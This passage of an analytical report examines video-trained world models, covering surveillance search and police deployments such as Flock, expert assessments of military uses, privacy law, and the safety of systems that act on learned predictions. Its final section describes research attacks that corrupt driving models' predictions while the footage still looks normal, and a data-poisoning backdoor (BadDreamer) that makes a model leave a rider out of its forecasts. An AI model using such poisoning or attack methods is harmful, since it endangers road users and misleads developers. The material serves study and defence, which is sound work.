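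Without the search step, the multimodal model answered 64.6% of the questions correctly. Searching helped more with questions about finding a person from a photo, where it raised accuracy from 49.5% to 60.5%. Park and colleagues also tried four encoders for the search, all trained on pictures and text, and overall accuracy varied only from 64.8% to 66.0%. The experiment didn't include a video-pretrained encoder, so it can't show whether one would do better.

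### What video training adds about motion

*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared V-JEPA with SigLIP, an image-language model similar to CLIP. In one test, a simple probe used a model's features to compare the speeds of two copies of a clip, which played at the same speed or different speeds. There were three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The probe was right 86.7% of the time with V-JEPA's features and 36.4% with SigLIP's. Another probe correctly identified whether a clip was running forwards or backwards 80.8% of the time with V-JEPA's features and 65.3% with SigLIP's.

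A user who types questions wouldn't automatically benefit from the motion information in these features. When the researchers connected V-JEPA to a language model and trained it on ordinary captions and questions, it answered the speed questions at chance level. Accuracy rose to 92.8% after they added altered clips to the training, such as reversed or sped-up copies, with questions whose answers depended on the change. The result establishes that video-trained features contain more information about motion. The test clips mostly show people handling objects, so the result doesn't establish how well the features would work on a distant figure in a car park.

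### Following people and predicting their paths

Re-identification software follows people across cameras by converting each picture of a person into a vector and looking for similar vectors from other cameras. It relies mainly on clothing and build. On Market-1501, a standard set of pictures from six cameras outside a supermarket, image-based methods have for several years ranked a correct match first in more than 95% of searches, so training on dense video can improve little on that test. The real task is harder because of changes of clothing, poor light and long gaps between sightings. Park and colleagues' questions each concern a single video, so they don't measure how well a model matches people across cameras.

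A program can predict where someone will walk from their recent positions, without a video model. In the usual tests, which use the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, the program gets 3.2 seconds of a person's positions and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. Good methods can get within about half a metre of the final position, but only when scored on the best of 20 guesses. A video-trained model might do better by detecting that someone has turned their head or reached for a door, but showing this would require comparing it with a program that gets only the positions.

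### Flagging unusual behaviour

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) names CLIP and I3D as the two most used encoders for detecting unusual events in video. I3D is an older video network trained on labelled clips of human actions rather than by predicting missing video. In *Look Inside Each Video*, Song and Lee (2026) trained the same four simple classifiers on features from each encoder. The table gives each encoder's best score, which is the chance that a frame from an unusual event ranks above a normal frame. Guessing would score 50%.

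| Test collection | CLIP | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 97.18% | 92.06% |
| UCF-Crime | 80.40% | 81.40% |
| XD-Violence | 90.78% | 90.45% |
| MSAD | 89.76% | 86.47% |

The image-language model matched or beat the video network on three of the four collections. But these classifiers gave every frame in a video the same score, so they had no idea when anything happened. They did well because the standard test pools frames from all the videos:

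pooled score = w × score within videos + (1 − w) × score between videos

In the UCF-Crime dataset, only 0.388% of the comparisons behind the pooled score are between two frames of the same video, so even perfect timing would raise the score by less than 0.2 points compared with guessing the timing. A detector can score well by recognising which videos contain a crime, perhaps from the setting. In 120 training runs of existing detectors, replacing each frame's score with its video's average preserved a median of 98.8% of the advantage over guessing. High published scores therefore don't show that a detector could alert a guard at the right moment.

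The strongest evidence for video training comes from dashcam footage. *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models* (Orlova, Kerssies and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned networks of similar size to detect dangerous events on the road. A score of 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect detection.

| Model | Main source of training signal | Frames per 1.5 seconds | Danger detection | Ordinary action recognition |
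|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | Hidden pixels | 16 | 56.0 | 81.0% |
| SMILE | An image-language model's features | 16 | 54.8 | 83.4% |
| InternVideo2 | Video and language | 8 | 50.0 | 88.4% |
| UMT | An image-language model's features | 8 | 46.3 | 87.4% |

The models that were best at naming ordinary actions were worst at detecting danger. Orlova and colleagues conclude that language supervision favours appearance over motion. However, the number of frames may explain part of the difference. The two weakest detectors received half as many frames, while SMILE received the full number and came close to VideoMAE despite its language-based training.

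Further training on unlabelled footage of normal driving raised a smaller model's score from 52.1 to 54.9, and adding footage of accidents barely changed the result. If the same holds for fixed cameras, a city could adapt a detector using its everyday recordings, without collecting examples of crimes.

*Latent Clarity* (Samad, 2026) applied V-JEPA 2 to surveillance footage, with mixed results. It reports a score of 89.9% on selected one-second clips from UCF-Crime, but only 62.8% on the full videos, where earlier methods reached 88%. Using predicted features instead of observed ones raised average accuracy at classifying events from 34.9% to 44.5%. The predicted features also passed through an extra trained network, so the gain may not come from prediction alone. In a separate test, prediction gave its largest advantage, 8.9 percentage points, half a second before an event began, which is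 too late for a guard to intervene.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than these scores suggest. Software that checks every ten-second stretch of footage from 1,000 cameras would make 8.64 million checks a day. If 1% of normal stretches set off an alarm, staff would receive about 86,400 false alarms a day. If there were ten real incidents that day and the software caught them all, only about one alarm in 8,600 would be genuine. In the falling-ball experiment, V-JEPA 2's prediction error produced a false-alarm rate far above 1%.

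### What police and cities have deployed

The best-documented recent example of text search comes from Flock Safety, an American company with about 120,000 licence-plate readers and other cameras. In August 2025, it announced a tool that lets police search records and images in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police have used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people rather than cars. One officer searched for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

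*Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to retrieve footage of people in cars and on foot. The labels show what officers were looking for, but they don't show whether the software recognised loitering.

TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* summarises a WIRED investigation that found police can run free-form searches only on footage from full video cameras, not plate readers. That limit may not last, since the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, describes Flock's plans to let police request live video and 15-second clips from its plate readers. The company also sells Condor cameras, which can turn, zoom in on faces and follow people automatically. Schneier on Security's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* quotes reporters who watched one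 follow a man through a shop's car park.

Other Flock tools search for patterns of movement. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) criticises a feature that alerts police to vehicles whose journeys look "suspicious". *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (The Next Web) reports that Flock was also testing OS Investigate, which can combine vehicle sightings with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. Such tools need the times and places recorded by plate readers, but they don't need a model of how bodies move.

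None of these accounts identifies a model trained by predicting video. WIRED's reporters recovered OS Investigate's prompts and search forms, but not the model's underlying instructions. A model trained on captioned pictures could handle all the clothing searches described, so these searches aren't evidence that dense video training has changed policing.

Face recognition is an older technology that compares a face with stored pictures and doesn't need a video-trained world model. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes Flock as saying that its plate-reader system doesn't recognise faces. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025.

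France tested behaviour detection software from around the time of the 2024 Olympics until March 2025. The law allowed the software to detect eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects and dangerous crowding, and prohibited face recognition. The official evaluation found the software fairly reliable at detecting people in closed areas but poor at detecting abandoned objects and crowd movements.

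### Filming work and homes

Training robots on video from wearable cameras creates demand for new recordings of private places. In September 2025, the robot company Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to collect video of everyday activity. That November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on workers in southern India who folded towels with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

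Workers may agree to wear a camera because they fear losing shifts if they refuse. The camera also records people who never agreed, such as colleagues, customers, visitors and children. Developers can take precautions. For Ego4D, an academic collection of video filmed by more than 900 people in nine countries, researchers obtained consent from the wearers and removed identifying details where necessary. Footage with blurred faces can still reveal private information through voices, letters, medicine packets and the layout of a home.

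Movement data can identify people even without pictures. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair et al., 2023) identified individual players from a pool of more than 50,000 with 94% accuracy, using 100 seconds of motion. Everyone was playing the same game, so identifying people from household chores may be harder. But robot developers extract the same kind of head and hand movements from their footage, so deleting the video may not make the remaining data anonymous.

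Zhang and colleagues are more concerned about what a model could infer. Regular trips to a bathroom at night might suggest an illness, and repeated visits might reveal a relationship, even if nobody labelled either in the data. A model connected to a building's sensors could also keep a continuous record of who is where. Zhang and colleagues present such inferences as a risk and don't measure their accuracy. They also expect knowledge of physical work, such as how a crane operator carries out a lift, to move from workers to the companies that record them.

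A good simulator could reduce filming in kitchens, as it might on public roads, but developers would still need real footage to build and check it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest deleting unnecessary raw data once a simulator has passed its checks. Simulation is more likely to reduce repeated filming of familiar places than the first round of filming in new ones. A developer whose robots keep improving with more footage also has a commercial reason to keep filming.

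### What European and American law covers

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance. The Act classes identification from recorded footage as high-risk but doesn't ban it. The EU has moved to postpone the main high-risk obligations beyond their original date of August 2026.

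Biometric identification means comparing someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics with a database of known people. Searching for "a man in an orange vest" generally falls outside that definition, so the ban covers face recognition much better than the text searches that image-language models have made easy. EU data protection law still requires police searches to be necessary and proportionate.

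The AI Act also bans indiscriminate collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases, but it doesn't ban collecting the same footage to train a world model. If people in the footage are identifiable, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies, and a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people filmed. European regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because of their employer's power over them. A 2022 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice gives extra protection to data that indirectly reveal someone's health.

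The United States has no general federal privacy law. Illinois has one of the strictest state laws, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get written permission before collecting scans of face or hand geometry. People can sue violators for $1,000 or more. Software used by robot developers often locates 21 points on each hand in a video, so a court may have to decide whether that counts as a scan of hand geometry. The law doesn't apply to government agencies or to contractors working for them, so it does little to restrict police cameras.

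The Constitution sets some limits on police surveillance. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to aerial cameras that let Baltimore's police retrace people's movements across the city. Neither ruling settles whether police need a warrant to search ordinary street footage by description. Police can also buy some data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. A bill to prevent this passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the ACLU of Maine.

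### Cheaper analysis or a new ability

So far, AI has mainly reduced the cost of analysing existing footage. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours a day, which would take 3,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch. The cost of employing them used to protect most people from scrutiny, even where cameras were common. Losing that protection is a serious change, but image-language models and databases account for most of the change. Training on dense video adds a smaller risk. It improves recognition of motion, with the clearest advantage in dashcam tests, but has not been shown to predict crimes early enough to prevent them.

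A more capable video model could still spread quickly, because the cameras and search tools already exist. Stanley observes that machine vision is much easier to use when people can direct it in ordinary language, and that such models may increasingly run on local computers. A shopkeeper, landlord or abusive partner could then analyse footage without sending it to a company that might detect the misuse and cut off access.

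## Military and infrastructure uses: expert assessments

Experts expect world models to help states design weapons, fly drones despite jamming, attack industrial plants and rehearse missions. The evidence is strongest for drones, where one civilian research system reached its goal in a little over half of its real-world flights. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to identify a military system, either deployed or being tested, that uses a world model trained on video.

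Most of these claims come from two July 2026 assessments, one by Tran for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and one by Zhang and colleagues for Stanford's HAI. Both are expert judgement, and neither institute measured how much a world model would help a weapons designer or an attacker. Tran notes that nobody has published a comprehensive assessment of the security implications.

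Li, a co-author of the Stanford brief, was also chief executive of World Labs, which the brief discloses in a footnote. The brief calls early American leadership in world models an urgent national security priority and recommends public support for shared data and simulators, which could benefit companies like hers. But it also warns about misleading simulations and about a few firms controlling the technology, which doesn't obviously help a company that sells world models.

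The main claims depend on different kinds of training data:

| Claimed use | Data the model would mostly need | What ordinary video could add |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons with fewer tests | Measurements from tests or trusted simulations | Very little |
| Flying drones without satellite signals | Camera images paired with the drone's movements | General knowledge of scenes and motion |
| Attacking industrial control systems | Sensor readings and control commands from similar plants | Almost nothing |
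| Rehearsing missions | Maps, scans and pictures of the place | Realistic scenery and movement |

### Designing weapons with fewer tests

Weapons programmes already rely heavily on simulation. According to Tran, the software for nuclear and hypersonic systems is classified, specific to one field and checked against decades of test results. She argues that a robust general world model would let less capable states develop advanced weapons quickly, because established powers' test records would be less of an advantage.

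Such a model would have to predict temperatures, pressures and stresses under extreme conditions, and its users would need to know how large its errors were. Ordinary footage doesn't record these quantities and rarely shows anything close to those conditions. Today's video models make mistakes on much simpler physics, such as how a falling object speeds up.

A model trained on measurements might do better, if its developer could get them. Tran expects the main obstacle to shift from test sites and specialists to data and computing power, but much of the data on weapons comes from test sites, and the states that own it keep it secret. A state without test records would struggle both to train the model and to check it.

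Established weapons states would have an easier time using world models. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, its laboratories maintained the arsenal using simulations checked against data from about 1,000 earlier tests. A learned model can imitate a conventional simulator and run much faster, which helps an organisation that already has a good simulator. World models may therefore widen the gap between weapons states and others at first, and narrow it only later.

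Commercial and free software can already do more ordinary engineering calculations, such as the airflow around a small aircraft. A new tool could still add risk by letting non-specialists use that software. But a language model that writes and runs code could do this too, without any training on video.

### Flying without satellite signals

A drone that loses its satellite signal has to keep track of its position, sometimes over hundreds of kilometres, and may also have to avoid trees and buildings. Tran argues that a world model could help by giving the drone a richer picture of its surroundings from its sensors.

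Existing tools already partly solve the first problem. Older attack drones estimate their position from their own movement, and newer ones compare camera images with stored pictures of the ground. *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (NV) reports that Russia has added such a system to two of its attack drones, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president. The stored pictures come from Google's maps, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. All of these accounts rely on Ukrainian officials.

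Matching pictures to a map doesn't require a world model, and American cruise missiles have done it since the 1980s. The matching works less well over featureless ground or places that have changed, where a better model of the scene might help. Researchers have mostly tested world models on a different problem, flying around obstacles.

The most informative of these tests used a drone with a single forward-facing camera. In *Skytopia*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scanned 94 real places, turned the scans into realistic simulated scenes and collected 32.5 million frames of flight in them. During training, one part of the network uses the drone's intended movement to predict a compressed description of the next view. Another part must recover the movement from that prediction, which stops the first part from ignoring the movement and extrapolating from earlier views. When a drone moves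 sideways, nearby objects shift more in the picture than distant ones, so learning to predict these shifts teaches the network about depth, which a single camera doesn't measure.

In unfamiliar simulated places, Skytopia reached a given point in 57.8% of attempts, compared with 37.5% for a version trained without either task. Its collision rate was 26.2%, compared with 52.7%. This is good evidence that learning to predict the effects of movement helps a drone fly. It is weaker evidence for training on ordinary video, because the simulated flights came with recorded movements. Skytopia had to predict descriptions supplied by a ready-made video network, so video may have contributed to the gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

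On a real drone, Skytopia reached the goal in 11 of 20 indoor flights when a motion-capture system in the room supplied the goal's position, which a jammed drone would not have. With only a picture of the goal, Skytopia succeeded in 34 of 60 flights across an indoor space, an open site and woodland. It keeps no lasting memory of where it has been, and the researchers didn't test how well it handles moving obstacles.

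Longer routes are harder for world models. In *DroneWAM*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several models on simulated flights with random wind. The version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot movements took 65 seconds to plan a route, and its average error was 66% of the route's length. The DroneWAM model took half a second and had an error of 6%, mainly because it uses a network trained to output a flight plan instead of searching through candidate movements. But when DroneWAM and two other models had to fly while receiving new images, none completed the task. Yao and colleagues conclude that their system isn't ready for real-world use.

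A world model can also keep a drone flying during brief gaps in its sensor data. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) flew a real drone 24.7 metres while repeatedly withholding its sensor data for five seconds at a time. The drone covered 76% of the distance using predictions, which got worse during each gap and recovered when the data returned. Its world model learned from depth measurements rather than ordinary video. *AirDreamer* (2026), which also uses a depth sensor, says that using world models to fly through unknown, cluttered places is still largely unstudied.

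Military drones also have to carry their own computers if an enemy can jam their link to a data centre. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that AI as capable as today's best general-purpose models won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. Skytopia shows that a specialised navigation model can be much smaller, but such a model can do far less. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* reports that American drones still need a lot of help from pilots.

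In the closest publicly reported military project, the American company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drone swarms that select targets autonomously, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026). The report doesn't describe the planned AI as a world model, and developers can also use such footage to train ordinary software that recognises vehicles and people. But the footage could be enough to train a world model, since it is about half as much video as Meta collected for V-JEPA 2. It would be especially valuable for that purpose if it came with the pilots' commands.

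### Attacking industrial control systems

Tran argues that the hard part of attacking a plant's control system is understanding the plant well enough to cause a particular physical effect. That understanding has required specialist knowledge and, in some cases, years of work by a state. She expects that world models trained on industrial process data will reduce how much data an attacker has to gather, but that the attacker will still have to study the particular target.

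Ordinary video has almost no bearing on this claim. A camera in a chemical plant shows pipes and tanks, but the temperatures, flows and pressures inside them appear only in sensor records. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to model such plants, but he says no existing technique can build a complete model of a system with thousands of sensors. Plant owners also have little reason to publish their records, and Tran herself notes that computing power can't replace those records. An attacker would have to steal them or obtain a model someone else had trained on similar plants, so companies that build such models will need to protect them.

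Tran expects the effect to be greatest in industries whose physics is well understood. But engineers in those industries already have good conventional simulators for designing plants and training operators, so a learned model may add the least risk there. Where the physics is poorly understood, a learned model could add more risk, but its predictions would be harder to check. Tran cites no experiment in which a world model helped anyone plan an attack, so the size of the added risk is unknown.

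Defenders could also benefit. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford suggest that a city could use a world model to study how the failure of one service would affect others. Separate tools already simulate many such failures, but the tools are hard to combine during a fast-moving crisis. Operators can also train a model on their own plant's records, which gives them an advantage over attackers.

### Rehearsing missions

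Zhang and colleagues expect world models to make military training environments quicker to build and change. Units could rehearse remotely with allies, at lower cost and with less exposure to enemy surveillance. Countries with little combat experience could test plans for unfamiliar conditions.

Armed forces have used simulators for decades, and the Stanford brief describes conventional simulation as mature. Its main drawback is the time specialists need to build each environment. Other methods are already reducing that work. Skytopia, for example, used a handheld scanner to make its scenes and added conventional physics software. But a military often can't scan the place it needs to simulate. A world model could fill in the missing parts from a few pictures, but those parts would be guesses, and a soldier might learn to expect a door that doesn't exist.

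The accuracy a model needs depends on the purpose of the rehearsal. To learn a route, people need a layout that stays the same when they turn round, which Genie 3 could maintain for only a few minutes. To test a plan, they also need accurate predictions of the weather, the equipment and the enemy's decisions, and a model won't be able to predict an enemy's decisions just by learning physics from video. According to the brief, a simulation could make a plan look more ready than it is, especially if the enemy uses deception or interferes with sensors. The brief cites no measurements of whether people perform better after rehearsing in a generated world.

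Cheaper rehearsal is still the most plausible of these uses in the near term, because trainers can correct some mistakes and keep using conventional simulators for the rest. According to the brief, world models are also likely to help with supply planning and intelligence analysis, where they could make uncertain forecasts look more precise than they are.

It also warns about drones and robots that act with little supervision. If two countries give their machines different amounts of freedom and keep the limits secret, each may misread the other's moves in a crisis. Any autonomous weapon can create this danger, whether or not it uses a world model.

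### Physical data, chips and China

Tran writes that China has a deliberate, state-backed lead in world models. As evidence of China's priorities, she cites a 2025 research roadmap whose goals include building world models. Her argument about data relies on *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The two assessments are therefore not independent on this point.

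Luong argues that China benefits from a cycle in which companies use cheap, openly available models in factories and robots, then improve the models with the data they collect there. American export controls mainly restrict the advanced chips used to train the largest models. Luong believes the controls do little to slow this cycle, because small models can do much of the work in factories.

One of her examples is a factory in Guangdong where AI used high-definition cameras to inspect products. Equipment repair rates fell by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI inspection can save a factory money, but not that the footage would improve a general world model. Software that looks for defects doesn't have to predict what will happen if a robot moves something.

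China's robot programmes provide more relevant evidence. AgiBot, a Chinese company, supplied most of the robot recordings for Nvidia's Cosmos 3. China can evidently produce data that other countries lack, but American developers can use it too when Chinese companies publish it. Zhang and colleagues write that the Chinese state is funding robotics and shared data collections, while the United States has relied mainly on private laboratories.

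Having many factories doesn't automatically give developers a large, usable dataset. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Chinese law also restricts the sharing of personal data. Selling robots abroad would bring in more varied data, but other governments can restrict those sales. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's role as an assembly hub could make other countries dependent on it, but that China needs access to their markets to profit from AI beyond the models.

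The argument for the importance of chips is that more computing power lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments on the same data. According to Luong, four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, although another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Zhang and colleagues are uncertain whether China's emphasis on physical data can reduce its need for the most powerful computers.

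Computing power hasn't decided who leads in video models so far. China's ByteDance came first in the October 2026 test of physics in generated video, though Google and OpenAI didn't compete, and Nvidia built DreamZero from a video model made by China's Alibaba. Computing power would matter more if much larger video models turned out to make robots much better.

Robots and drones also need chips to run a finished model. GovAI says Nvidia's Jetson is the most widely used chip for this purpose and that America's adversaries in China and Russia use it too. The United States therefore leads in making these chips but hasn't kept them from its rivals. GovAI also warns that American AI companies restrict military uses of their best models and keep the weights private, so the strongest models that a drone developer can freely adapt may be Chinese.

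## Failures, attacks and safeguards when systems act on learned predictions

A robot that predicts the outcome of a plan before acting can reject plans that would hurt someone, but only if the prediction includes the hazard. In simulation, one agent that plans using predicted safety penalties learned to avoid nearly all violations. There is much less evidence from real machines. Researchers have also corrupted a driving model's predictions without making the pictures look wrong.

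### One error, six stages

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that its camera can't see. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location. Its world model then predicts a clear path, its planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop.

The survey divides such systems into six stages. A fault at any of them could contribute to the collision:

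| Stage | What the system does | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data and observations | Collects training data and camera images | The latest image arrives late |
| State and memory | Combines images into a description of the scene | The description drops the obstacle once it is out of view |
| Dynamics and imagination | Predicts what would follow each action | The model overestimates how quickly the robot can brake |
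| Evaluation and planning | Scores the predicted futures and picks a plan | The score rewards speed and ignores a known risk |
| Action and control | Turns the plan into movement | The brakes respond late |
| Feedback and update | Records the outcome and may retrain the model | The log records the wrong action |

The later stages decide whether an early error causes harm. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

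stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

The robot needs 0.86 metres to stop if the delay is 0.2 seconds, and 1.46 metres if it is 0.6 seconds. If the obstacle comes back into view 1.2 metres ahead, a robot with the shorter delay stops in time, but one with the longer delay hits the obstacle at about 1 metre a second, even though both made the same memory error.

Wang and colleagues trace a failure to the stage where the first safety-relevant error occurred, which in this example is memory. Faster brakes would prevent this collision but leave the memory fault in place. The collision alone would not reveal that fault, so investigators need records of the system's estimate of its surroundings, the futures it predicted and the plans it rejected.

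Poor logging can also create new faults. Suppose the planner proposes driving on, but an emergency system overrides it and brakes. If the log pairs "drive on" with the safe outcome, a model retrained on it may learn that driving on was safe. The log therefore has to include both the proposed action and the one the robot carried out.

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors matter. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately altered part of a learned model used to balance a simulated pole on a cart. Control became much worse, but the model's predictions of recorded data were no less accurate.

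The survey cites 163 works but doesn't count how many tested real machines. Of those that did, one used a world model's prediction errors to detect unexpected forces on a quadcopter, another tested an adaptive safety controller on a radio-controlled car, and a third tested a separate recovery controller on physical obstacle avoidance. Wang and colleagues say there is much less direct evidence on the safety of world models than evidence from neighbouring fields such as robotics. Studies of real systems also often lack the records needed to tell a bad prediction from bad timing or a badly chosen goal. The six stages are a useful checklist for an investigator, but the evidence doesn't show which stage fails most often.

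### Errors in driving and robot models

Faulty predictions are easier to measure than the accidents they might cause. Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, had six video generators produce scenes based on real driving or robot recordings. Panacea, Vista and MagicDriveDiT specialise in driving, This&That specialises in robot scenes, and the other two are general-purpose models. Two AI judges scored the videos from 1 to 4, where 4 means realistic:

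| Model | Picture quality | Consistency over time | Match to instructions | Physics | Traffic rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Panacea | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Cosmos | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This&That | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Not tested | 2.5 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
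| Vista | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Every model got its lowest or joint lowest score on consistency over time, which should fall when objects suddenly appear, vanish or change shape. In one video, a blue car appeared abruptly from behind a truck. A planner that relied on such a video could lose track of an obstacle, much like the robot in the survey's example.

The ranking of the models means little because they received different inputs and generated clips of different lengths. Panacea produced only eight frames, which gave errors less time to build up. Baraldi and colleagues also say that human raters would be more reliable than AI judges. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

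The study also tested three robot controllers in simulators. Octo, the controller that Meta compared with V-JEPA 2, put the right object on its target in 16% of 288 familiar tasks and in none of 75 tasks with new instructions. RT-1-X succeeded in 1.7% of 119 familiar tasks and 4% of the new ones. RoboGen broke the study's physical criteria, for instance by hitting the table, in five of 11 tasks. These results are weak evidence about world models. Octo and RT-1-X turn a picture and an instruction directly into movements without predicting the next scene, so their failures can't come from mispredicting it.

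### Attacks that leave the picture looking normal

An attacker can cause prediction errors. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that generate driving video from information such as road maps and the positions of nearby objects. They had full access to the models' weights and slightly altered this information inside the models. The resulting videos lost little picture quality, but in one a green light became red, and in another a vehicle changed speed and then disappeared.

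Volunteers with driving experience rated whether the videos showed traffic correctly, stayed physically coherent and depicted proper responses to danger. By their ratings, attacks aimed at a particular change succeeded in 55% of cases on one model and 41% on the other. When GPT-5 applied the same criteria, the rates were 30% and 19%. A developer who used an AI model to screen generated video could therefore miss many corrupted clips. But the paper gives no comparable figures for unaltered videos, so ordinary generation errors may account for some of the successes.

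Guo and colleagues then examined the effect on systems that learn from generated video. A program that locates objects on the road scored 30.2 without generated video. Its score rose slightly to 30.9 with clean generated video, but fell slightly below 30.2, to 29.8, with video corrupted by the attack.

The paper also reports that corrupted video made planning about 20% worse. This figure seems to average a 14% increase in the mean distance between the planned and recorded paths, from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and a 27% increase in the collision rate, from 0.15% to 0.19%. The test only compared plans with recorded journeys, so it can't tell us how many crashes the attack would cause on the road. But the results show that developers who train on generated video need to check where it came from as well as how it looks.

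Wang and colleagues describe another attack, BadDreamer, which corrupts training data so that a driving model leaves a visible rider out of its forecasts. A second network that learned to plan from this model then failed to steer around the rider. The attack deliberately causes an error like the robot's memory error, although this test also did not involve real driving.

### The case for checking plans before acting

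Supporters of world models argue that explicit predictions make AI safer because engineers can check them. A controller that turns camera images directly into movements doesn't output a prediction to check. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says that world models offer a more structured path to transparency because they represent the environment's dynamics explicitly.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, builds a whole design on this idea. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost:

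total cost = task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the predicted states

LeCun aims for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Suppose such a system controls a robot that has to put a kitchen knife in a drawer. The task cost falls as the knife gets closer to the drawer, and the guardrail cost is high whenever the blade is near a person. The guardrail applies to every step, so the planner will reject a route that passes close to a child even if it ends safely. A user can change the task but not the guardrails. The planner can also prepare for the worst of several possible futures.

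WebDreamer uses a multimodal model to predict the effects of its actions before it clicks on anything. LeCun (2026) therefore overstates the contrast with his own design when he says, in later slides, that agents based on language models have no way to do this. His design differs in requiring a search over predicted outcomes, with fixed guardrails, before every action.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger assurance than a low predicted cost. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes mathematically, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't. For the knife robot, the specification might require the chance of the blade touching a person to stay below one in a million per hour.

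Any such proof is only as good as the world model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would provide:

- **Level 0:** there is no world model.
- **Level 1:** the world model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can read.
- **Level 2:** a learned system produces causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to established scientific ones.
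- **Level 3:** human experts fully audit the causal models.
- **Level 4:** a proof shows that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- **Level 5:** the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary.

Today's video-trained models belong at level 1. The proposal therefore supports using world models for safety but gives little support to training them on video and trusting the result.

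A calculation in the paper shows how quickly a safety guarantee can weaken as a plan gets longer. If a plan is safe in the model for n steps, and the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the probability that the plan is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this guaranteed minimum falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. LeCun uses the same formula against language models, arguing that one wrong word can spoil an answer. The formula also applies to long rollouts in his own design, although replanning from new camera images can correct many errors before they matter.

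Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model well enough for a proof. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than the others because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

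The paper suggests specifying the range of things a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a robot could assume that a child may run in any direction at any moment. It wouldn't need a model of how children behave, but it would have to keep well away from them.

### How well the safeguards work

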